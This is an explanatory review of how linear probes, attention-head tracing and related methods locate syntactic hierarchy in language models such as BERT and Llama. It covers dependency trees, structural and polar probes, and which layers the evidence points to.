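# Locating syntactic hierarchy inside large language models with linear probes and attention-head tracing

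## Sentence structure, model layers and three claims about representation

Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict missing or upcoming words. Nobody gives them a grammar, yet they mostly write grammatical sentences, even when a verb is far from its subject. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked inside these networks for traces of the nested structure that linguists ascribe to sentences. Some train a linear probe, a small separate model that predicts grammatical structure from the network's internal states. Others trace the behavior of individual attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Much of the debate in the field is about what such findings establish, because researchers may recover a structure from a network's internal states that the network does not use when it writes.

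### Why word order is not enough

In the sentence "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject of "moves" is "mouse", although "cat" stands next to the verb. A rule that took the nearest preceding noun as the subject would pick "cat". The verb form would still be correct, since both nouns are singular, but in "The mouse by the cats moves" the same rule would yield "move". A noun like "cat", which stands near a verb without being its subject and can mislead a model or a probe, is called an attractor. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) built a set of sentences like these, with up to three nouns between the subject and its verb, to measure how accurate probes are on them.

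The nearest-noun rule ignores structure, which linguists often draw as a dependency tree. Every word but one attaches to the word it depends on, its head. The remaining word is the root, normally the main verb. "The mouse by the cat moves" has six words and therefore five links:

| Dependent | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | mouse | determiner |
| mouse | moves | subject |
| cat | mouse | modifying noun |
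| by | cat | preposition |
| the | cat | determiner |

Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words, and linear distance is how many positions apart they are. "Mouse" and "moves" have a tree distance of 1 and a linear distance of 4. "Cat" and "moves" have a tree distance of 2, because the path runs through "mouse", and a linear distance of 1. In many ordinary phrases, such as "the cat", neighbours in the tree are also neighbours in the string, so a method that only tracked position would still get many links right. It would fail on pairs like the two above, where tree distance and linear distance differ.

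The tree above follows Universal Dependencies (UD), the annotation scheme behind most syntactic probes. The UD project reports more than 600 contributors. *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks (collections of sentences with their trees) in 186 languages for the November 2025 release.

Some of its links are matters of convention. One could instead attach "cat" to "by" and "by" to "mouse", as an earlier scheme did with prepositions, and the tree distance from "cat" to "moves" would then be 3. Universal Dependencies' *case* guideline drops that arrangement so that a language which marks the same relation with a noun ending gets the same tree. In the parallel phrase "the office of the president", its *nmod* guideline attaches "president" directly to "office". Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, explain that the scheme gives priority to direct links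 between content words. They sort the links into 37 types and concede that the status of function words such as articles, prepositions and auxiliaries is controversial. A probe's score therefore measures agreement with one defensible analysis of a sentence, and some of its "errors" may fall on links that grammarians dispute.

A constituency tree, the main alternative to a dependency tree, groups words into nested phrases. For example, "the cat" is inside "by the cat", which is inside "the mouse by the cat". The inner nodes of a constituency tree are phrases, whereas every node of a dependency tree is a word.

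### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

Nearly all of these language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each token's vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. BERT-large, an older model from Google, has 24 layers; Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have 32. When a word consists of several tokens, Diego-Simón and colleagues average the tokens' hidden states so that each word in the tree has one vector.

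Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. To update the hidden state at "moves", a head multiplies that state by a learned matrix to get a query vector. It multiplies the state of each token it can attend to by another matrix to get that token's key vector. The dot product of the query and a key is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A high weight on "mouse" means the head reads mostly from "mouse".

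The query-key match determines only where the head's information comes from. A third matrix turns each token's hidden state into a value vector, the head sums these vectors according to their weights, and an output matrix converts the sum into the vector that the layer adds at "moves". In symbols, with *a*ᵢⱼ for the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, the head adds W_O Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ W_V *h*ⱼ to the hidden state at *i*. The value and output matrices determine what information is transferred, so the attention weights alone don't show it. A head that attends from verb to subject could copy the subject's number, its meaning, or very little of use. The other main part of a layer, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately, so information about "mouse" can reach the position of "moves" only through attention.

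Models differ in which tokens a head can attend to. BERT and its relatives process the whole sentence at once. They are trained to fill in masked words, and a head at "mouse" can attend forward to "moves". GPT, Llama and Qwen work from left to right and predict the next token, so their heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. In these models, the hidden state at "mouse" is the same whatever follows, and it cannot contain a link to a verb that has not yet appeared. The model chooses between "moves" and "move" using the hidden state at "cat", the last token before the verb, so the information that the subject is singular has to reach the attractor's position.

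### Probes and minimal pairs

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network into two parts at a hidden state. The layers below produce the vector, and the layers above turn it into an output. A probe takes the same vector as input but feeds nothing back into the model. To train one, researchers run annotated sentences through the model and store the hidden states of one layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They fit the probe on some of the sentences and score it on others, and usually repeat this for every layer.

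A linear probe does little more than multiply the hidden state by a matrix. For a simple property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, it returns a probability for each label. For whole trees, researchers usually use a structural probe, which maps hidden states to a space where squared distances approximate tree distances. A probe this simple is less able to compute the syntax itself. But the method assumes that the model encodes its syntactic knowledge in its activations, and in a form that a linear map can recover, as *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) spells out. When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing or encoded in another form.

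Minimal pairs test a model through its outputs. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For a left-to-right model, researchers add up the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens. A model like BERT does not assign sentence probabilities this way, so researchers mask each token in turn, take the log-probability of the original token given all the others, and add those up.

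The standard English collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built it by writing 67 templates, filling them with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, and generating 1,000 pairs from each. The templates cover a range of topics, including agreement, reflexive pronouns, question formation, and words like "ever" that need a negative context. The original paper sorts them into 12 phenomena, while later work, including that of Agarwal and colleagues, counts 13. Templates sometimes produce odd sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both members of a pair are then equally odd. Twenty people judged five pairs from each template. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual judgements matched it 88.6% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would outperform the typical single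 annotator. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes counterparts in Chinese (CLiMP) and German (DistilLingEval).

Success on a minimal pair does not show how the model chose the right sentence. In BLiMP's "These casseroles disgust Kayla", the subject comes directly before the verb, so the nearest-noun rule gives the right answer. "The mouse by the cats moves" versus "The mouse by the cats move" is a harder test because the noun nearest the verb, "cats", is plural, while the subject, "mouse", is singular.

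### Three claims and the tests that bear on them

Suppose that a probe recovers the link between "mouse" and "moves" from layer 16 of a 32-layer model. At least three claims are in the neighbourhood of this finding:

- The structure is decodable from layer 16: a probe can read the link from the hidden states there.
- The model computes the structure at layer 16: something in that layer works the link out, and earlier layers did not already hold it.
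- The model's output depends on the structure: without the link, the model would do worse at choosing between "moves" and "move".

In terms of Harding's cut, decodability concerns the vector itself, computation concerns the layers that produced it, and dependence concerns the layers that come after. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in earlier studies were tempted to treat recoverable information as information the model uses.

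Probe accuracy on unseen sentences is direct evidence of decodability. It is poor evidence that training has taught the model anything. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of a transformer on an arithmetic problem, reports that some non-trivial quantities were highly decodable before training had begun, even though a linear model on the raw inputs recovered them much less well. Random weights had evidently mixed the inputs in a way that put those quantities within a probe's reach. (The "computed" of that title means that the answer causally depends on the quantity, which is the dependence claim and a different matter from where a model works something out.)

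For the claim about computation, a probe's score at a layer matters less than the change from the layer before. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, adapted a measure from *Conditional probing* (2021), which compares a layer with a fixed baseline. They measured a probe's accuracy at predicting the position of a word's head from two adjacent layers together, then subtracted its accuracy on the earlier layer alone. In English BERT, the probe did best at layer 5, but the largest gain came at layer 1. Across seven BERT models in different languages, the best score came at about layer 6 on average and the largest gain at about layer 2. A peak in the middle of a model can thus mark where information has accumulated. Even the gain is only a correlation, though. It shows that something became easier to read, and an intervention is needed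 to show which component caused that.

The usual intervention for this purpose is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a corrupted input, replace one hidden state with its counterpart from a clean run, and see whether the right answer returns. To test whether the output depends on the structure, they also use ablation, which means removing a component or a direction from the computation and measuring the damage. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied all of these methods to very small two-layer models with one attention head per layer. The models learned to close nested brackets, as in "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could decode both the depth of nesting and the tree distance between brackets, but ablating the directions that carried depth and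 low-dimensional distance information hardly changed the models' accuracy. Blocking attention to the one bracket that needed closing cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. Patching recovered none of the lost performance before the second layer's attention and all of it afterward, which places the decisive step in that attention.

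The same researchers then trained a model of this design on subject–verb agreement with up to three attractors. The model reached at least 99.2% accuracy, and a probe recovered the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from verb to subject reduced the model's accuracy to chance in three of four training runs, but not in the fourth, presumably because that model had learned to use another route.

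When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the query and key vectors of the bracket models, they found that depth and distance do help direct attention in the second layer. A null result from ablation therefore applies only to the place and method of removal. Hu and colleagues also stress that later components can partly compensate for a disabled attention head, so a small effect may understate what the head normally does.

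A model's prediction can also depend on tokens from which a probe decodes little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision transformers that count objects. Patching the middle-layer object tokens changed the prediction, although probes found little count information in them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. The same reasoning applies to language models, where a low probe score does not show that a layer is unused.

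If syntax trees can be decoded from a model, whether the model "represents" syntax depends partly on how the word is defined. In machine learning, any internal state may count as a representation. Harding proposes a stricter definition, under which a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Under this definition, a probe alone can never show that a model represents a tree. The third condition is meant to explain errors. For example, a model that writes "The mouse by the cats move" might have misrepresented "cats" as the subject. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition, and also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the concept less general.

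A successful intervention also doesn't establish what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If disabling a head disrupts agreement, the head matters, but it might find the subject, copy the number of whichever noun another head has found, or merely keep the later layers' inputs within their normal range. To distinguish these accounts, researchers have to derive a different prediction from each. If a head finds subjects, its attention from the verb's position should stay on "mouse" when "cat" becomes "cats", and should follow the subject when the two nouns are swapped.

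## How a linear probe recovers a syntax tree

A classifier that reads one hidden state at a time can detect whether a noun is singular or plural, but a syntax tree is a set of relations among all the words of a sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a way to test for the whole tree at once. The method relies on tree distance, the number of links between two words in the tree. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because joining every pair at distance 1 redraws it. If a linear map could place the word vectors so that the distances between them matched the tree distances, the tree could be decoded from the hidden states. In "The mouse by the cat moves", such a map would have to place "moves" closer to "mouse" than to "cat".

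### From hidden states to a predicted tree

The probe takes the hidden states of a single layer, one vector *h*ᵢ for each word *i*. All that researchers train is a matrix B, and the probe's distance between two words is the squared length of the difference between their vectors after multiplication by B:

d_B(*i*, *j*) = ‖B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

BERT-base has hidden states of 768 numbers, so a B with 64 rows contains 49,152 parameters. The probe applies the same matrix to every word of every sentence. The rows of B define a small part of the hidden-state space, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the syntactic subspace. Anything in a hidden state that falls outside this subspace has no effect on the distances. This is useful because hidden states also encode a word's meaning, its position and other information, which would distort distances between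 the full vectors.

To fit B, researchers need sentences with known trees. Writing d_T for tree distance and *n* for the number of words in a sentence, they look for the matrix that minimizes

Σ (1/*n*²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(*i*, *j*) − d_B(*i*, *j*) |

where the outer sum runs over sentences and the inner one over pairs of words. This is an L1 loss, meaning that the penalty for each pair is the plain size of the error. If the probe puts "cat" and "moves" at 0.9 when their tree distance is 2, that pair adds 1.1. Dividing by *n*² stops long sentences from dominating. Most of the pairs are not links: "The mouse by the cat moves" has 15 pairs and 5 links, and a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 19 links. Training therefore rewards getting the overall layout right, including words that are far apart in the tree.

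The probe computes a distance between every pair of words in a new sentence from the hidden states alone. The researchers turn these distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues do this with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from shortest to longest and links each pair unless a path already joins the two words. The score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. "Undirected" means that the score ignores which word in a link is the head, and "unlabelled" means that it ignores the type of relation.

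Researchers still use this method. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) both train a probe matrix with 64 rows.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because that worked better in practice, but they left open why it did. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*.

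Ordinary distances cannot reproduce a tree that branches. In the example sentence's tree, "cat" is directly connected to "mouse", "by" and "the". If ordinary distance equalled tree distance, "mouse" and "by" would each be 1 from "cat" and 2 from each other, which is possible only if "cat" is halfway between them. By the same argument, "cat" would also be halfway between "mouse" and "the". But then "by" and "the" would be at the same point, although their tree distance is 2.

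Squared distances can reproduce any tree. Give each link its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Place the root at the origin, and place every other word at the position of its head plus the vector for the link between them. Each word then stands at the sum of the links on its path from the root:

| Word | Position | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| moves | 0 | 0 |
| mouse | e₁ | 1 |
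| The | e₁ + e₂ | 2 |
| cat | e₁ + e₃ | 2 |
| by | e₁ + e₃ + e₄ | 3 |
| the | e₁ + e₃ + e₅ | 3 |

Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the links that their paths from the root share and leaves one unit vector for each link between the two words. These vectors are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the result equals the number of links. For example, "cat" minus "moves" is e₁ + e₃, which has a squared length of 2. "By" minus "The" is e₃ + e₄ − e₂, which has a squared length of 3, matching the three links between them (by–cat, cat–mouse, mouse–The).

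This exact embedding needs one dimension fewer than there are words, so five here. A network could more easily build an approximate one by giving each link a random direction, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. No step of the computation would have to handle the tree as a whole. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power below 2, some trees cannot be embedded. An embedding always exists for powers above 2, but the team knows of no simple description of it.

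Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Hewitt and Manning note that this does not affect the predicted tree, because taking square roots leaves the word pairs in the same order and Kruskal's algorithm depends only on that order.

The construction shows that hidden states could hold a tree in this form, but real hidden states match it only loosely. In an exact match, the squared length of each link would be 1. Coenen and colleagues found that in layer 16 of BERT-large, the average ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of relation.

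### How a wrong tree can score 80%

Suppose a probe gets most of the example sentence right but places "cat" too close to the verb. It puts cat–moves at 0.9, mouse–moves at 1.3, the other four true links at 1.0, and all remaining pairs further apart. Kruskal's algorithm then proceeds as follows:

| Pair | Probe distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cat–moves | 0.9 | added, wrongly |
| The–mouse, cat–mouse, by–cat, the–cat | 1.0 | added, correctly |
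| mouse–moves | 1.3 | rejected, because a path through "cat" already joins them |

The predicted tree contains four of the five true links, a UUAS of 80%. Joining each word to the next would get two of five. But the probe missed the link between the verb and its subject, and attached the verb to the nearest noun instead. Of the five links, this is the most important to check before concluding that the model encodes hierarchy.

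A much less serious disagreement gives the same score. Under the older convention for prepositions, "cat" attaches to "by" and "by" to "mouse". A probe that returned that tree perfectly would also match four of the five links in the Universal Dependencies tree, and it would identify the subject correctly. Hewitt and Manning trained on distances partly so that a model could differ from the annotators on such points and still show roughly the same overall structure.

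*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the 2019 paper, examines the subject–verb link in four sentences with progressively more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. In BERT-large, the subject stayed close to the verb in all four, although the trees contained other mistakes, such as an article attached to a verb. The link was also largely unchanged when the verb had the wrong number, which suggests that the probe was not just pairing singular nouns with singular verbs. The post presents the four sentences only as an illustration. But on a far larger set of controlled sentences, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the noun next to the verb misleads trained probes, much as in the worked example.

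One remedy is to compute the score separately for each type of relation. Vigneaux and colleagues did this for 42 relations in BERT-base and four other models and found large differences. The probe was best at fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries (the "was" of "was sold"). It was worst at adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", where "burned" is linked to "forgot". Adverbial clauses are about as common in their data as passive auxiliaries, so rarity does not explain the gap. They attribute most of the variation to the linear distance between the linked words and to how diverse the heads of a relation are. The probe also recovered links between verbs and their objects better than links between verbs and their subjects, so it can have a good average score and still do worse on the links that agreement depends on.

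The probe can also recover a link well without getting its length right. Coenen and colleagues found that links for passive auxiliaries were among the longest, at around 2.5, while those for adverbial clauses were among the shortest, at around 1.2. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern makes sense because the spanning tree depends on relative distances. It keeps an overlong link if no competing pair of words is closer.

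### Depth and the direction of links

The distances don't determine which word in a link is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second matrix so that the squared length ‖B*h*ᵢ‖² of each word's transformed vector approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The deeper word in any link is the dependent. In the ideal embedding, one matrix would give both distances and depths, because the squared lengths in the last column of the table above equal the depths.

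Two separately trained probes can give conflicting answers. If we combine the faulty tree from the worked example with correct depths, "cat" (depth 2) is linked to both "moves" (depth 0) and "mouse" (depth 1), so it has two heads, while "mouse" has none. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) avoids this by feeding both kinds of prediction into the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which searches for the best tree in which every word except the root has exactly one head. Because the resulting trees are directed, the paper can score them by the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words with the correct head.

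### The results of 2019

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. They trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, a set of annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles. Its trees followed Stanford Dependencies, a predecessor of Universal Dependencies, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those of most later studies.

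| Source of the distances | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same, through an untrained recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
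| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The distance correlation is a Spearman rank correlation. For each word, it compares the true order of the other words by tree distance with the predicted order. The last column gives the share of sentences in which the depth probe identified the root.

Nearly half of the true links join neighbouring words, so a chain linking each word to the next scores 48.9%. The untrained network is a stronger baseline because it mixes information from the whole sentence into each vector, though it hasn't learned how to do so. It reached 59.8%, and its predicted trees differed from the chain in mostly simple ways. Measured against this baseline, training accounts for 20 points of BERT-base's score. This large gain is good evidence that training made syntactic structure linearly decodable.

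The structure was also compact, since in all three models the scores stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, out of a possible 768 or 1,024. The recent studies use 64 rows because of this result.

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a conventional parser that has the same small number of parameters. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, so the hidden states held more information about syntactic links than the structural probe had extracted. The structural probe generally did better on a second, less common metric. The parser probably did better on UUAS because the structural probe is trained to fit the distance between every pair of words, while UUAS measures only the links.

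Hewitt and Manning expected more powerful probes to parse better, but finding more links would not test their hypothesis. Their strict hypothesis was that one fixed distance over the whole representation space encodes the position of every word relative to every other.

### What later probes add

**The orthogonal probe.** B tells researchers little about which directions in the hidden states matter, because many different matrices produce identical distances. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, removed most of this ambiguity. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretching along each axis, then another rotation. The final rotation changes no distances and can go. What remains is a rotation, whose axes are perpendicular unit vectors *v*ₘ, and a weight *s*ₘ for each axis:

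d(*i*, *j*) = Σₘ *s*ₘ² (*v*ₘ · (*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))²

The new form is mathematically equivalent to the old one, and on BERT-large it performed almost identically, with a distance correlation of 0.842 compared with 0.843 for the old form. It was somewhat worse at memorizing random trees, which is an advantage in a probe. On randomly generated trees it had trained on, the correlation fell from 0.242 to 0.220 for distance and from 0.206 to 0.136 for depth.

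The main benefit is that the weights can be inspected. For tree distance, all but 189 of the 1,024 weights shrank to almost zero, and deleting the dimensions with near-zero weights made no difference. Depth needed far fewer dimensions. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty that pushed more weights to zero, a single dimension still gave a depth correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.858 for the full probe. The correlation for tree distance fell to 0.746 with 14 dimensions. This difference is expected from the geometry, since depth is one number per word, while an exact embedding of a tree needs a new dimension for every link.

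They also trained one probe on several tasks with a shared rotation. The probe used 126 dimensions for tree distance. It also used 23 of these to measure how far apart words stood in the sentence, but none to place words in a hierarchy of meanings (a spaniel is a dog, a dog is an animal). The syntactic subspace thus seems to be separate from this kind of word meaning but to overlap partly with word order.

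**The head-word probe.** Agarwal and colleagues also trained a probe that predicts direction without a second matrix. For each word, the probe picks the head from all the other words plus an artificial root symbol. It scores these candidates by their distance from the word after a linear map, and it is trained with a classification loss instead of the L1 loss. Distance is the same in both directions, so the direction must come from comparing candidates. In the example, "mouse" must be closer to "cat" than "by" is, and "moves" must be closer to "mouse" than "cat" is. The link nearer the root must be shorter each time, so the distances cannot simply equal tree distances, in which every link has length 1.

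The head-word probe's UAS was generally higher than the UUAS of the study's other two probes, which shows that the direction of dependencies is decodable too. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's initial embedding from its hidden state before training, to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning.

None of these probes identifies the type of a relation. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape, but who chases whom depends on which noun is the subject. In the ideal embedding, the difference between a word and its head is the vector for their link, so the direction of that vector can carry information. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the idea that such differences encode the syntactic relation. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues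 (2024) built the polar probe on this principle. The distance between two words shows whether they are linked, and the angle shows the type of relation.

One probe recovers the type and direction of each syntactic link using a single matrix trained on two losses. The first is the structural probe's L1 loss. The second compares the directions of difference vectors for pairs of links, which should be parallel if the links have the same type and perpendicular if not. To label a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction of each relation in the training data. It then identifies the head by whether the link points the same way as the matching relation's average or the opposite way.

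The two losses cannot both reach zero, so training yields a compromise. Exact squared distances require all the links in a sentence to be perpendicular, including links of the same type. The example sentence has two determiners, "The" and "the", attached by e₂ and e₅. If these were the same vector, the positions of the two articles would differ only by e₃, and their squared distance would be 1 instead of 3. The compromise did little harm on natural sentences, since the polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's.

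The polar probe distinguished relation types much better than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types, where 50% is chance. The polar probe reached 95% and the structural probe 74%. The untransformed hidden states reached 80%, probably because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, which narrows down the possible relations. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights stayed at 50%.

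A stricter measure, the labelled attachment score, requires both the correct head and the correct relation. At layer 16, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 60.6% on Mistral-7B and 62.9% on Llama-2-7B. BERT is by far the smallest of the three models, but it is the only one that uses the context on both sides of a word, which may well explain its lead. The best polar probe for Llama-2-7B had 128 dimensions, so adding relation types did not require a much larger subspace.

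Linear probes can also recover constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps et al., 2022) concatenates the vectors of each pair of adjacent words and trains three linear classifiers on the result. The first predicts the label of the smallest phrase that contains both words, the second predicts how much deeper or shallower that phrase is than the one for the previous pair, and the third predicts whether the first word forms a phrase by itself. Together, these predictions are enough to rebuild the entire tree. Constituency trees are a more demanding target than dependency trees in one respect, because only 54% of the word groupings in the Penn Treebank's constituency trees also appear in its dependency trees, while 97% of those in the dependency trees appear in the constituency trees.

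The trees rebuilt from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had a labelled F1 score of 82.6%. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. The baseline, a BERT with trained word embeddings but otherwise random weights, scored 51.4%. RoBERTa still scored 72.8% when two thirds of the words were replaced by others that fit the same grammatical slots, which turned the text into nonsense. Because the classifiers read vectors from several layers at once, these results show that the model as a whole contains the phrase structure in linear form, but do not locate it in any particular layer.

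## Which layers the probes point to

A structural probe reads one layer at a time, so researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer and compare the scores. Hewitt and Manning got their best results from layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and from layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Many later studies also found a peak near the middle. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, with a cut-off in July 2025. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where in the model syntax was easiest to detect, most often the middle layers.

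Graichen and colleagues point out that most of these studies describe the middle layers as encoding syntax more strongly than other layers, not as the only layers that encode it. The boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers also varies across studies, so layer 16 of 24 could count as either.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and languages. BERT accounts for 30% of the 3,074 results in the review's database, or 58% with its variants included. Of the articles, 69% cover only English, and only 13% compare bidirectional models with left-to-right ones, although some studies test a wider range, such as Agarwal and colleagues' probes of 32 models. These percentages describe the whole database, not just the 56 studies, but they suggest that the middle-layer result mostly applies to BERT on English text.

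Publication bias is a further concern. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and Graichen and colleagues suspect that negative results are less likely to be published. Such a bias should distort findings about whether probes detect syntax more than findings about which layers they detect it in.

Some indirect evidence points to the middle layers in newer left-to-right models. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) reports structural-probe scores for each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with and without extra training that supplies the models with parse trees. The extra training raised the scores mainly in the lower and upper layers. The middle layers may have gained less because they already made most of the tree available, though the smaller gain could have other causes.

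### Small phrases first, main-verb links later

UUAS averages over all the links in a sentence, so a single curve cannot show whether some kinds of link become readable before others. *Derivational Probing* (Someya et al., 2025) therefore scores two groups of links separately. The macro structure consists of the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. The micro structures are the phrases below that level, such as a subject or object with its articles and adjectives. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the link between "mouse" and "moves" is macro, and the other four links are micro.

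For each layer ℓ, they took a weighted average of the hidden states from the initial word embeddings up to ℓ, learned the weights, and trained a structural probe on the result. The score S(ℓ) thus reflects everything the model has produced up to that layer. They then computed an "expected layer", which weights each layer's number by the improvement it brings:

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0))

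where L is the last layer. Suppose that a three-layer model starts at a UUAS of 40% and reaches 60%, 75% and 80% at its three layers. The gains are 20, 15 and 5 points, so the expected layer is (20 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 40, or about 1.6. The best layer is 3, but half of the improvement came at layer 1.

Someya and colleagues trained their probes on 40,000 single-clause English sentences and tested them on 5,000 more, using trees from an automatic parser. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro links had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types. Phrases inside the subject or object had lower expected layers. They conclude that BERT builds its trees from the bottom up.

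Another explanation is that BERT links nearby words first. Links inside a phrase (micro links) tend to be shorter than links around the main verb (macro links), and Vigneaux and colleagues found that linear distance accounts for much of the variation in which links a probe recovers. Researchers would have to compare macro and micro links of the same length to separate the two explanations.

Someya and colleagues also asked whether the timing matters for agreement. They used sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and checked whether BERT preferred "avoid" to "avoids". BERT-base was correct in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. The macro links tended to form earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures. In one BERT-large success, the subject and verb were linked around layer 5, while in one failure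 they were linked only around layer 12. Someya and colleagues suggest that a model connects the main verb to its dependents best within a certain range of layers, and that it can do so too early or too late.

This evidence is weak because the two models made only 33 errors between them, the pattern reverses from one model to the other, and nobody changed the timing to see whether the errors changed too. One of BERT-base's failures is also hard to explain as a wrong attachment. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so a model that treated "architects" as the subject would still have chosen "avoid".

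### Results from methods that do not fit trees

Other researchers look for syntactic structure without training a probe on trees, and their results are less concentrated in the middle layers. An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, adapted a technique from brain research. When people hear four syllables a second, with every two forming a phrase and every four a sentence, their brain activity shows rhythms at four, two and one cycles per second. An and colleagues gave language models an unbroken series of four-word English sentences, such as "fat rat sensed fear", or four-syllable Chinese ones, and recorded the activation of each hidden unit in the feed-forward networks.

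A model has no clock, so the analysis treated the text as if it arrived at four words a second. It then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into regular cycles. A unit whose activation repeats every four words has a peak at 1 Hz, the sentence rate, and one whose activation repeats every two words has a peak at 2 Hz, the phrase rate.

To find the units of interest, An and colleagues shuffled each unit's activations 1,000 times and kept the units whose rhythm fell outside the range of 95% of the shuffles. These units occurred almost evenly across all the layers. Differences between layers appeared only after a stricter selection. For this, they ran the models on a control text with the words of each sentence in random order, and kept the units whose rhythm was much stronger in the real text than in the control. For the Chinese sentences, this gave the following picture:

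| Model | Where sentence and phrase units are most common | Correlation between the two kinds across layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | middle layers | 0.754 |
| Gemma | early layers | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 | early layers | 0.994 |
| Llama 2 | later layers | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1 | later layers | 0.886 |
| GLM-4 | later layers | 0.993 |

These labels are loose. In slides for the same work, An put GPT-2's units in the early to middle layers. An and colleagues report in an appendix that Gemma had such units in both its first and deeper layers when they considered English and Chinese together.

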